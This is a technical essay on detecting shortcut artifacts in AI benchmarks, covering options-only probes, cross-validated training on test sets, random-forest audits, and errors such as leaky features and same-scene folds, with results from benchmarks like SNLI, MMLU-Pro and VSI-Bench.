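JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the label shares for that feature differ between the training and test sets. It lowers the score of a cue that works in one set but not the other. In the SNLI sample described earlier, 84% of the hypotheses with "sleeping" were contradictions. If the rest divide evenly between the other labels, the top line of the formula is 0.128, out of a maximum of 0.222 for three labels. Huang and Zhu got 0.14 for "sleeping", the strongest cue they found in SNLI. The five strongest cues in MultiNLI were "never", "no", "nothing",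 "any" and "anything".

Listing the strongest cues shows which words are responsible, but it can miss a benchmark with many weak cues. SWAG asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a scene. Its top cue, "football", was only about half as strong as "sleeping" in SNLI. Yet RoBERTa picked the right continuation 58% of the time without seeing the scene, compared with 25% by chance. Huang and Zhu had found more cues in SWAG than in their other nine datasets combined.

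Logistic regression is a simple classifier that can combine weak cues by giving each one a weight and adding the weights up. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) applied it to 19 language model benchmarks, covering subjects such as moral judgment, causal reasoning and law. The cues were single words, word pairs, or measures of readability and vocabulary. The classifier cannot reason about causes or the law, so whatever it predicts correctly can be predicted without those skills.

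Pacchiardi and colleagues scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which here is the same correction for guessing as in the previous section, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect score. Kappa was fairly high on some benchmarks and near zero or negative on others. The benchmarks with high kappa were not noticeably easier for language models, so high kappa did not just reflect easier tests. Some of the figures are probably noisy, since two benchmarks had only 95 questions to divide between training, validation and testing.

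The same kind of classifier can help test whether stronger models use the cues. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into the pairs that fastText had classified correctly and those it had not. Three leading inference models of the time scored 92% to 93% on the first group and 69% to 73% on the second. This gap suggests that the models used the cues, but some pairs in the first group may be easy for legitimate reasons. For example, a sentence about a dog does imply one about an animal. Pacchiardi and colleagues made the same split for 44 language models. Where word cues predicted the answers well, the models often did better on the questions that the classifier got right. But some models showed no gap on those benchmarks, large gaps also appeared where the cues predicted little, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

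A probe can work without a vocabulary. The six features that Namjoo and colleagues used on the two-option TruthfulQA are a negation at the start, the number of negations, the amount of hedging, the word count, the average word length and the variety of words. A quarter of the true answers start with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A rule that calls an answer true if it starts with a negation and false otherwise would therefore be right 59.5% of the time. Adding the other five features raises this to the 68.9% given earlier.

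Namjoo and colleagues applied the same features to 13 more benchmarks. They report AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The probe's AUC was 0.715 on TruthfulQA, 0.821 on MedHallu (a test of spotting made-up medical answers), and 0.973 on HaluEval QA. It was close to chance on two older question-answering benchmarks, BoolQ and PIQA.

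### Picking the odd one out

Some shortcuts are easy to write down as rules. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) proposes two for the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA, in which exactly one option is correct. The first rule eliminates any option that, if true, would make another option true. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and two of the options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing, so the rule eliminates both. The second rule picks the option that is least like the others.

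On a sample of 256 questions, where guessing scores 22.4%, picking the odd one out was right 73% of the time. Using whichever rule left fewer options, and guessing among those, scored 79.6%, close to the best published model score at the time. But this figure depends on a person's judgment of which options were alike, and Turner acknowledges that a logical error in applying the first rule may have raised it slightly. When the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules without seeing the questions, it scored 66.6%, a safer figure that is still about three times chance.

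Turner's colleague Mark Kurzeja found an even simpler rule for HaluEval QA. Labeling every answer longer than 27 characters as made-up gives 93.3% accuracy. GPT-3.5, which could read the question and the supporting facts, got 62.6%.

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, explains where the odd-one-out pattern came from. They designed TruthfulQA for free-form answers and wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of one another, so that graders would recognise different wordings. Their original multiple-choice test computed the probability a model gave to each answer and took the highest. Other researchers later began showing models all the options for the same questions at once. This created a shortcut, because the right answer stood out from a group of similar wrong ones.

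### The answer options without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested how well language models can pick the correct answer from the options alone, without being given a rule for choosing. They removed the questions from MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation), and prompted four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt included between 5 and 25 solved examples from the same benchmark, also without their questions, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

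The models did significantly better than always choosing the most frequent answer in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it chose correctly 58.5% of the time. People wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style is a likely explanation. Larger models also tended to score higher, which suggests that a benchmark can become easier to solve from partial input as models improve.

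Balepur and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the tests. They gave each model the question with four copies of the right answer, with four blank options, or with no options, and asked for the letter of the correct option. A model could do well only if it remembered the letter. The models did better than always guessing the most frequent correct letter only once, and barely. This makes exact memorisation unlikely, although the check would miss a model that had trained on the questions with the options in a different order.

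They also had the models judge each option separately as true or false, and converted these judgments into a multiple-choice score. If a model accepted three options and one was correct, it got one third of a point. The models did worse this way on ARC and MMLU than when they saw all the options together, so part of their success came from comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one option at a time, as one would expect if the clue lies in the style of each ending.

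*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as picking the only item that does not belong in a kitchen. The models also recalled facts, eliminated options and, as in the earlier soda-can example, tried to infer the missing question.

### Audits from 2026

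Benchmarks that fail these tests are still in use. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular fake-news dataset on which researchers often report accuracy above 99%. Its 21,417 genuine articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier given only each article's subject label separated the two groups perfectly, because no label occurs in both. The name "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In a random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

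After Verma removed the subject labels, the agency's name and the duplicates, the F1 score of a linear classifier on weighted word counts fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed fakes and false alarms. The classifier needed only 543 labeled articles to reach 0.933, and it still scored 0.926 without the 1,000 words with the largest weights. It apparently relies on the publishers' general style, which no list of forbidden words would remove.

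Verma's word-count classifier received the whole article, but deciding whether a report is true generally takes evidence from outside it, which the benchmark doesn't provide. When Verma tested the trained classifiers on LIAR, an independent set of fact-checked statements, they ranked a random false statement as more suspicious than a random true one only 54% to 57% of the time. LIAR's statements are much shorter than news articles, which may account for some of the drop.

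Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue*, found a similar problem in a benchmark they had built. It has 3,000 excerpts from supportive conversations, and the task is to decide whether an AI's reply moves the person in a harmful, neutral or productive direction. They trained a probe on fields such as the source of the excerpt, the type of scenario and the template family, with no access to the conversation. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, was 0.9946. A classifier trained on words and word pairs scored above 0.92. The best of their own methods, which models the person's emotional state, scored 0.9353.

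The metadata probe's score of 0.9946 shows that the labels followed almost mechanically from how the benchmark was built. A model under test normally receives only the conversation, so it could not use the metadata directly. The word-count score is a more serious problem for comparing models, because every model receives the words.

Han and colleagues then built a new set of 500 situations, each with one harmful, one neutral and one productive reply of the same average length. The task was now to separate harmful replies from the rest. The metadata probe scored 0.40, the same as never calling a reply harmful. The word counter scored 0.50, about the same as flipping a coin. Their own best method scored 0.65. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the new task has two labels instead of three, but the method's lead over the word counter appeared only after the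 shortcuts were removed.

The same approach works for robot benchmarks. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions, and 79 papers reported results on it in March 2026 alone. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a probe with 90 million parameters that received the camera images and a code for the task number instead of the written instruction. It completed 99.0%, 100.0%, 98.8% and 92.4% of the trials in LIBERO's four parts. The best published results on those parts were 99.8%, 100.0%, 99.5% and 98.8%, from models with up to 3 billion parameters.

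The result means that a robot need not understand LIBERO's instructions, because they come from a fixed public list and a number can stand in for each one. The probe still received the task's identity, so the instructions are not shown to be irrelevant. The scores may be slightly too high, because Jiang and colleagues saved several versions of the probe and reported the one that did best on the test.

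On CALVIN, where the robot tries to complete five tasks in a row, the probe completed between 3.1 and 3.9 on average, while the best published systems complete 4.5 to 4.8. It did much worse on two benchmarks with more variety, scoring about 60% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 19% on RoboCasa, where the best results are 96% and 79%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these two benchmarks lack the shortcut. That is reasonable for this probe, but a different one might still reveal a shortcut.

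Their own experiments on a fifth benchmark, SimplerEnv, show why. The small probe scored 0% on it, while the best published result is 97.9%. SimplerEnv tests robots in a simulator, but models for it are usually trained on recordings of real robots. Jiang and colleagues trained even smaller models, one for each task, on 120 demonstrations recorded in the simulator under conditions close to the test. These succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, one fewer than a well-known model 40 times their size. The improvement over the probe came mostly from training on data that resembled the test.

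Probes that rely on prompting have the same limitation. A language model given a few solved examples can use its general knowledge and compare the options, but it is unlikely to discover that many of VSI-Bench's counting answers are "2". Similarly, the people who answered DAQUAR without the photographs could make sensible guesses, but they had not trained on the dataset, and they scored nine points lower than a model that had. A low score from an untrained probe therefore doesn't show how much a model could learn from the benchmark's own regularities.

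## Training a strong model on the test distribution

A designer can find out how much a model could learn from a benchmark's own regularities by training one on questions that leave out whatever the skill requires, as in any partial-input baseline. Here, though, the model is a language model with billions of parameters, and it trains on the test distribution, either the test questions themselves or more questions made in the same way. The designer scores it only on questions it has not trained on.

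SNLI came with 550,000 training pairs, so the researchers who tested it in 2018 trained their probes on those. Many newer benchmarks have only a test set, and designers often check them for shortcuts by prompting an existing model. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of spatial reasoning about video streams, reports such a check on 12 other spatial benchmarks. GPT-5.4 received the questions and answer options without the visual input, and its scores ranged from 42 points above random guessing to 2 points below. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), 17 recent models answered three video benchmarks from the text alone, and every family of models scored more than 20 points above random guessing.

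These checks are zero-shot, meaning that the model answers from a prompt without any training on the benchmark's questions. They measure what a model can already do, and even a score below chance can hide a usable pattern. OVO-S-Bench removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone. On one of the remaining task types, GPT-5.4 scored 9.5%, where guessing gives 25%, because the filter had left questions whose most plausible option is wrong. Picking at random among the three options that GPT-5.4 did not choose would score about 30%. A prompted model has no information that its first choice is usually wrong, but a model trained on a few hundred such questions might well learn to avoid that choice.

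Training on the test set is normally considered cheating, because a model that has seen the answers can repeat them. Brown and colleagues use the phrase deliberately to describe an audit of the benchmark. The benchmark's designer trains a model, called the probe, on test questions and treats its score as a property of the questions, whereas a competitor would present the score as evidence of the model's skill. The designer scores the probe only on questions outside its training data, so memorising answers doesn't raise its score, and a probe that never sees the image or the question cannot be fully exercising the intended skill.

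Honest developers can exploit a test set's regularities without using the test set itself, by generating more questions from the same templates and training on those. A designer who runs the audit before release also learns how much such training would raise scores.

### Answer options without the question

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They trained on the benchmark's training split if it had one. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test set and scored the model on the other half. The last column of the table applies the correction for guessing described earlier.

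| Benchmark | Chance | Score after training on options alone | Equivalent share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |

Before training, the same Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown only the answer options. That is 13 points above chance, compared with 31 after training, so a designer who had only prompted the model would have missed more than half of the advantage it could learn. On HellaSwag, the trained model scored 87%, whereas earlier researchers had reached up to 70% by prompting. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, even though prompting without the question works less well there.

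Two MMLU-Pro questions that the trained model answered correctly have options that could give away the answer. One asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The right option lists six structures, while each of the nine wrong ones lists three. The other asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. Nine options are numbers with the unit J/K, and the right one is a bare "0". Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model, worked through the entropy question without the options and got it wrong. Chandak and colleagues offer these as examples of what a model could exploit, but they did not establish that length or the missing unit decided the trained model's answers.

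They suspect that options written by language models make a benchmark easier to solve by shortcuts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong options that took MMLU from four options per question to MMLU-Pro's ten. SuperGPQA used language models to expand GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose designers had taken explicit measures against options-only shortcuts. The most direct comparison uses YourBench, a tool that has a language model write both the questions and all the options from a document. The trained model scored 61% on YourBench's imitation of MMLU, compared with 39% on the original. A gap of 22 points on the same subjects is substantial evidence, although the comparison isn't a controlled experiment because the two versions also have different questions.

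The 51% on MMMU-Pro is probably too high, unless the split between training and test data kept copies of the same question together. MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, presents each question in two formats, one with separate text and images and one with everything in a single picture. Chandak and colleagues pooled the two formats. A random split can therefore put one copy of a question in the training half and the other in the test half, and the model can then score by remembering the options.

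A weaker model can miss shortcuts that a stronger one finds. Chandak and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeBERTa, an older type of model with about 500 million parameters. It scored about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU, HellaSwag and the two-option TruthfulQA. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which have ten options, its training error never fell, so it had not learned the task. A designer who had tried only DeBERTa could have concluded that MMLU-Pro was free of shortcuts, when in fact DeBERTa couldn't keep track of ten options. The training error is worth checking before treating a low shortcut score as evidence that a benchmark has few shortcuts.

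### The Test-set Stress-Test

Splitting a test set in half leaves the probe only half of the questions to learn from, and the half it trained on gets no score. Brown and colleagues avoid both problems with cross-validation. Their Test-set Stress-Test randomly divides the released test set into five folds. It trains a fresh copy of the model on four folds, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been held out once. Each question thus gets a score from a copy that never trained on it.

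Brown and colleagues use Qwen2-7B, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters. It receives the questions and any answer options but no images or video. To save computation, they train it with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and they make a single pass through the four training folds.

For a multiple-choice question x, the bias score s(x) is again the held-out copy's probability for the right option. Some benchmarks also ask for numbers. VSI-Bench gives partial credit for a number that comes close. It takes ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, and awards a tenth of a point for each tolerance that is larger than the relative error. For these questions s(x) is the credit that the copy's answer earns. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions, and the gain compares it with the original model:

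score = average of s(x) over all questions

gain = score − the same model's zero-shot score

A VSI-Bench question might ask how many chairs are in a room, where the right answer is 2. The benchmark's 5,130 questions are split into five folds of 1,026. If the chair question is in the third fold, a copy of Qwen2-7B trains on the other four, except for a tenth of their questions, which are used to monitor training. That leaves about 3,700 training questions. Roughly 400 of them are about counting, and over half of those have the answer "2".

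After training, the copy reads the chair question for the first time. Without the video, it answers "2", which is correct, so s(x) is 1. If the room had held three chairs, the same answer would have been off by a third, which is within the four widest tolerances, so s(x) would have been 0.4. With five chairs, it would have been 0. Now suppose the original Qwen2-7B answers "4" to the same question. The correct answer is 2, so this is off by 100% and scores 0. The gain on this question is then 1 − 0 = 1, and all of it comes from what the copy learned from other VSI-Bench questions.

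*ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench by a different group, confirms that always answering "2" scores well on the counting questions. It gets 62%, although only 53% of the answers are "2". The extra points probably come from partial credit when a room contains three of the object.

### What the gain over zero-shot adds

The gains varied widely across the five benchmarks that Brown and colleagues tested. On VSI-Bench, the trained copies of Qwen2-7B averaged about 43, compared with about 25 for the original model.

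| Benchmark | Subject | Gain over zero-shot, in points |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | space and distance in video | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | counting, depth and position in images | 13.1 |
| MMStar | images, with questions chosen to require them | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | general understanding of video | 4.1 |
| MMMU | college-level questions about images | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks at the top use questions generated from templates, and a template used thousands of times tends to produce repeated answers as well as repeated wording. MMMU is at the bottom, but GPT-4o, a larger and more knowledgeable model, still correctly answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images.

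Brown and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difference between general knowledge and dataset regularities. A model learns chemistry or art history in earlier training, and several hundred other MMMU questions add nothing to that knowledge, but it can learn to answer "2" from a few hundred VSI-Bench counting questions. The zero-shot score therefore mostly measures knowledge and general test-taking habits, while the gain from training mostly measures regularities specific to the dataset.

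VideoMME fits the same explanation. *Watch Before You Answer* found that newer models do well on it without the video. However, training on its questions added only 4.1 points. A designer who wanted to repair VideoMME would do better to look for questions that a well-read person could answer without watching the video than to rebalance the answers.

The explanation has gaps. The version of MMMU that Brown and colleagues used has 900 questions across dozens of subjects, and each copy of the model trained on only around 650 of them. The model could easily miss a complicated pattern, and they describe a small gain as only a lower bound on what a model could learn. GPT-4o's 52.3% could also come partly from contamination or a general sense of which options look right, since a zero-shot score doesn't separate these from knowledge.

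The results for MMMU and MMMU-Pro also look hard to reconcile. Training on MMMU's questions and options produced no gain, while training on MMMU-Pro's options alone took Qwen3-4B to 41 points above chance. The possible duplicates may explain part of the difference. MMMU-Pro's additional options may also contribute, since wrong answers written later by someone else, or by a model, can differ in style from the original ones. The published figures also aren't directly comparable, because the 41 points include whatever Qwen3-4B could already do before training. Running both probes on both benchmarks would settle the question, but nobody has done so.

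MMStar served as a control. Its designers had selected questions that language models could not answer without the image, so few shortcuts should have remained. The gain of 5.4 points suggests that screening by prompts leaves some learnable patterns behind, but part of the gain may have another source. Removing the questions a model answers correctly pushes its score on the rest below chance. Training can then raise the score back to chance merely by making the model less likely to repeat its original wrong guesses, and this increase is included in the gain.

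Part of the gain can come from learning the answer format. On CV-Bench, the untrained Qwen2-7B often began its reply with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues scored these replies as random guesses, which leads to the gain of 13.1 points. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain to about 18.4, but about five points of that would have come from learning to reply with a letter, so they report the smaller figure. CV-Bench's gain also varied between about 13 and 18 points when they repeated the training or reshuffled the folds, while VSI-Bench's stayed close to 18. The figures support the claim that a model can gain a lot by training on either benchmark, but they don't support a ranking of the two.

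A small gain also doesn't mean that a benchmark needs its images. A model that had already trained on thousands of questions made like VSI-Bench's would have a high zero-shot score and a small gain, but the benchmark would be just as easy to solve by shortcuts. A designer needs both the trained probe's full score, which measures how easily the benchmark can be solved by shortcuts, and the gain, which helps to explain that score.

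### The random-forest audit

A fine-tuned language model produces a bias score for each question but no explanation of it. Brown and colleagues therefore add a second probe that is easier to inspect, a random forest. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. Each tree makes its prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether objects of this kind are usually longer than a metre. Brown and colleagues use 100 trees for multiple-choice questions and 200 for numerical ones.

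The forest receives features instead of the question text. The designers use simple text-matching rules to extract some of these features, such as which objects a question mentions, how many options it has, and its type. Other features are statistics from the training folds. For a question about which object is nearest, one feature is how often each candidate is the right answer elsewhere in the benchmark. For a question about size, the features include the average size of that kind of object. A question's own answer is never used to compute its features.

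On VSI-Bench, the forest scored 43.0, about the same as the trained language model, compared with 34.0 for always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question. Some of the forest's score comes from training on other questions about the same room, and it falls to 38.8 when all questions about a room are kept in the same fold. On CV-Bench, the forest scored 56.1, compared with 41.8 for guessing.

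VSI-Bench's questions about object size ask for the longest dimension of a named object in centimetres. The forest earned 61.4% of the available credit on them, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most frequent answer. Brown and colleagues then computed the importance of each of the forest's six features, which is the share of the trees' improvement in fit that comes from tests on that feature. The average size of the object's category had an importance of 0.968. This is an average of logarithms, which keeps a few huge objects from dominating it.

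So the forest mostly answers with the object's usual size. This works because many household objects vary little in size. In VSI-Bench, dishwashers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, and kettles average 23.8 cm with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm. An answer of 90 cm for a 94 cm dishwasher is off by about 4% and gets full credit. The average is a poor guess for ceiling lights, which average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, and for radiators, which vary nearly as much. A designer can respond by dropping the dishwashers or looking for unusual ones. *ReVSI* independently identifies the same weakness and leaves out toilets and beds because their sizes are nearly fixed.

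The importances can mislead because the six features overlap heavily. The category's name and its average size carry much of the same information, so a forest can rely on one feature and give the others low importance even if they are also informative. Brown and colleagues also warn that the importances explain how the forest answers, not how a multimodal model does.

A forest also doesn't separate quirks of the dataset from facts about the world. It has no prior knowledge, so it learns the size of a dishwasher from the benchmark in the same way it learns that "2" is a common count. A language model has already learned roughly how big a dishwasher is before it is trained on VSI-Bench. This probably helps explain why the two probes flag such different questions. Brown and colleagues compared the 1,000 questions with the highest forest bias scores to the 200 on which the language model improved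 most over zero-shot. Only 68 questions were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected for random lists of those lengths. The forest's list contained 31.2% of all the object-size questions, and the language model's contained 0.4%. The lists differ in length and rank questions by different measures, so their disagreement doesn't show that either probe is wrong, but a designer who wants to find both kinds of shortcut has reason to run both.

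The forest can also use only the features its designer thought to measure. The six surface features that Namjoo and colleagues apply to every benchmark have the same limitation. They work almost perfectly on HaluEval QA but reach an AUC of only 0.591 on SNLI, where 0.5 is chance, because SNLI's artifacts lie mostly in particular words such as "sleeping", which none of the six features records. A language model reads the text itself, so it can find shortcuts that nobody has thought of. The forest remains useful for showing what a suspected shortcut consists of.

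### Separate data or the test set itself

Designers who can generate as many extra questions as they like could train the probe on those and keep the test set only for scoring, which is closer to what a developer would do. Brown and colleagues also did this for VSI-Bench. They applied its question-writing procedure to other rooms from the same three collections of scanned interiors, drew 10,000 of the resulting questions, and used them to train LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model built on Qwen2.

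Training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench without video from 25.9 to 44.7. This 18.8-point gain is very close to the 17.9 points that the Stress-Test found inside the test set with fewer than half as many training questions. At least on this benchmark, cross-validation predicted well how much a developer could gain from training on separate data. The score with video also rose, from 37.0 to 57.1, so the advantage from seeing the video grew by only about one point. Someone who looked only at the scores with video would have taken the 20-point rise for an improvement in spatial understanding. *ReVSI* is consistent with this, since models trained on spatial data improve much less on its rebuilt benchmark than on VSI-Bench, though the rebuilt version also corrects many wrong answers and adds new kinds of questions.

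*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses another kind of video, short clips of people doing simple things with objects. Each question asks which of several similar actions a clip shows, such as opening or closing a box. The researchers first removed every question that their base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered correctly three times out of three without the video. On the remaining evaluation questions, the model scored 19.3% from the text alone, below the 25.7% expected by chance. They then trained it, with the videos included, on 57,000 separate questions filtered in the same way. Its score from the text alone rose to 49.8%.

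The rise occurred across models and did not require heavy training. Seven video models, with up to 32 billion parameters, each gained at least 20 points from the text alone. The score was far above chance after a single pass through the data, and also with only 1,000 training questions. Many benchmarks are about that size, so this last result is encouraging for anyone who has to train on the test set itself.

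Shin and colleagues' description of the questions reveals one regularity behind the shortcut, although they write that these regularities are hard to define. Half of their 16 groups of actions have only two members. To bring those questions up to four options, they added two actions that are never the right answer. A model that learned to ignore the added actions and guessed between the other two would get 50% on these questions, which make up 43% of the evaluation set. If it guessed at random on all the other questions, its overall score would be about 36%, over ten points above chance. The remaining 14 points or so must come from elsewhere, perhaps from some actions being more common than others. An untrained model cannot identify the added actions, so the filter could not have caught this.

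The 49.8% probably underestimates how well a model can do using only the text. The model was trained with the videos but tested without them, just as the RoBERTa model was trained with SNLI's captions but tested without them. A probe trained on the text alone would probably score higher.

Separate training data has several advantages over cross-validation when the designer can get it. There can be more of it, one training run is enough to score the whole test set, and questions about the same room can't end up on both sides of the split. But a model trained on separate data will miss patterns found only in the released questions, for example if someone selected or edited them by hand after they were generated from templates. Many benchmarks also have no source of further questions, because experts wrote each one. For those, cross-validation is the only option. Its main weakness is the small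 number of questions, which makes a high score more informative than a low one.

Neither approach needs much computation. On VSI-Bench, the five training runs of the Stress-Test process about 18,500 questions in total. Even if every question filled the limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), training would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. A data-centre processor that sustains 300 trillion operations per second would finish in about 45 minutes. In practice, small batches slow training down, but real questions are much shorter than the limit. Shin and colleagues ran each of their experiments, with video and up to 57,000 training questions, on a single processor. The random forest needs no special hardware, but someone has to write new features for each type of question. For a benchmark with ten types, that can easily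 take longer than fine-tuning the language model.

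## How the estimates themselves go wrong

The experiment that produces a shortcut score can itself have errors. In November 2025, Brown and colleagues published their Stress-Test, which trains a text-only model on part of a test set and scores it on the rest. They revised the paper in October 2026, and most of the main figures fell.

| Measurement, in points | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
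| Gain from training, CV-Bench | 33.3 | 13.1 |
| Gain from training, VSI-Bench | 31.4 | 17.9 |
| Gain from training, MMMU | 8.6 | −0.7 |
| Gain from training, VideoMME | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Random-forest score, CV-Bench | 75.5 | 56.1 |
| Random-forest score, VSI-Bench | 43.5 | 43.0 |

A designer would have concluded from the first version that MMMU has a fair number of learnable patterns, and from the revision that it has almost none. Several kinds of error can produce gaps of this size, and each is fairly easy to check for.

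### Answers that leak into the features

The random forest relies on statistics about the answers in the training folds, such as how often each object is the closer one. Using those answers is legitimate, but it's easy to look up the statistics incorrectly.

Suppose a CV-Bench question asks whether a book or a lamp is closer to the camera, and the book was closer in six of the ten training questions about this pair. A legitimate feature is the book's share, 0.6, which is the same whatever the answer to the new question. A leaky feature is the right answer's share, which is 0.6 if the book is closer this time and 0.4 if the lamp is. The leaky feature uses only training counts, but the designer needs the new question's answer to know which object's count to use. A probe with the legitimate feature can get about 60% of such questions right. A random forest with the leaky feature can get all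 of them right, because it can learn that a value above 0.5 means the answer is the object that was closer more often in training.

The revision lists one such feature for CV-Bench, the training-fold frequency of the right answer for a pair of objects, but Brown and colleagues exclude it from every forest score they report.

The designer can expose the leak by shuffling the answers among the held-out questions, rebuilding the features, and comparing them with the originals. The held-out features should be identical, since they should not depend on those answers. The designer can also run the probe on the rebuilt features and score it against the shuffled answers. On two-option questions with balanced answers, a clean probe should get about 50%, while a leaky one will do much better because its features depend on the shuffled answers.

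Including a training question's own answer in its statistics is a related mistake that lowers the score. If the training folds contain two kettles and the average kettle size includes both, then half of the average attached to each kettle question is that question's own answer. The forest learns to give averages too much weight and does worse on held-out kettles. Leaving each training question's answer out prevents this.

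### Questions about the same room

*Thinking in Space* (2024), which introduced VSI-Bench, generated the questions for seven of its eight tasks from metadata about each scene. According to *Reason, Then Re-reason* (2026), the benchmark has over 5,000 questions from 288 videos, or about 18 per video. If a designer assigns questions to five folds at random, the training folds for a held-out question will contain, on average, 13 or 14 other questions from the same video. The chance that they contain none is far below one in a billion.

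Questions about the same video can reveal parts of each other's answers. If one question establishes that the lamp appears before the sofa, it partly answers another question about the order of objects in that video. The random forest isn't given the video each question comes from, but an unusual combination of objects can identify it. Brown and colleagues note that some objects tend to appear early or late in VSI-Bench's answers partly because some questions share a video.

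Grouped folds, which keep all the questions about a scene together, remove this effect. On VSI-Bench, they lower the forest's score from 43.0 to 38.8, and its lead over always giving the most frequent answer from 9.0 points to 4.8. Nearly half of the forest's apparent lead therefore depended on training on other questions about the same scenes.

The lower figure better estimates how exposed the benchmark is to a developer who writes new questions about other rooms, because that developer has no facts about the test rooms. The language-model probe is probably less affected, since training only on other rooms raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score without video by about as much as the Stress-Test found with random folds.

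A designer has to choose what to group by. Grouping by image, document or room keeps the probe from using facts that a developer wouldn't have. Grouping by question template would go too far, because it would also hide regularities in the templates. A developer who copies the templates can learn those regularities, so the probe is supposed to find them.

### Scoring rules and answer formats

On MMMU, the gain is −0.7 points when measured by average probability but +5.4 when measured by top-1 accuracy, the share of questions on which the right option ranks first. For example, before training, a model might give the right option a probability of 0.95 on one question and 0.30 on another, where a wrong option has 0.40. After training, it gives the right options 0.70 and 0.40, and no wrong option on the second question has more than 0.35. The average probability has fallen from 0.625 to 0.55,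 but the model now ranks the right option first on both questions instead of one. Training that makes an overconfident model more cautious can easily have this effect.

Top-1 accuracy is closer to what a developer could gain, because leaderboards usually count correct answers. Probabilities are less noisy than sampled answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Using probabilities there instead of one sampled answer per question cuts the variance of the score by two thirds. Reporting both measures is sensible, particularly when a gain is so small that its sign depends on which one is used.

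Question format also affects these estimates. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compared asking models for an option's letter with scoring the text of each option, and found significant differences that varied by task. The letter format did notably worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, and giving models ten solved examples often didn't remove the difference. Any estimate based on the gain over zero-shot can therefore be too high. If the untrained model struggles with the format, training will raise its score even when the benchmark contains no shortcuts.

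On CV-Bench, some of the untrained Qwen2-7B's replies contain no option letter. Counting these as wrong instead of as random guesses raises the gain from 13.1 points to 18.4. Random guessing scores 41.8% on this benchmark, so the 5.3-point difference implies that about one reply in eight had no option letter, assuming such replies were spread evenly over the questions.

GPT-4o's scores without images have a similar weakness. Brown and colleagues count its unreadable replies, most of them refusals, as wrong, so the scores may understate how well it can guess. It got 44.8% on CV-Bench, 2.5 points below the much smaller Qwen2-7B, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because they use different scoring rules.

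A control run can separate the effect of format from that of content. The designer trains another copy of the probe on the same multiple-choice questions, but with randomly chosen answers. This copy learns to reply with a letter but not which letter is right, so its score measures the effect of format alone. That score is also a fair baseline for benchmarks such as MMStar, where earlier filtering has pushed the zero-shot score below chance.

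*How2Everything* (2026), which builds a benchmark from how-to instructions on the web, uses a different check. It trains a model on only some topics and tests whether the gains carry over to others, as they should if the model has mainly learned a format. The same check works for a probe, because learning to reply with a bare number should help with every numerical question in VSI-Bench, while learning that many counts are "2" shouldn't help with estimating the size of a room.

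### Reruns, splits and base models

Fine-tuning a model twice on the same questions gives two slightly different models, and assigning the questions to different folds also changes the result. This is why CV-Bench's gain varied by about five points.

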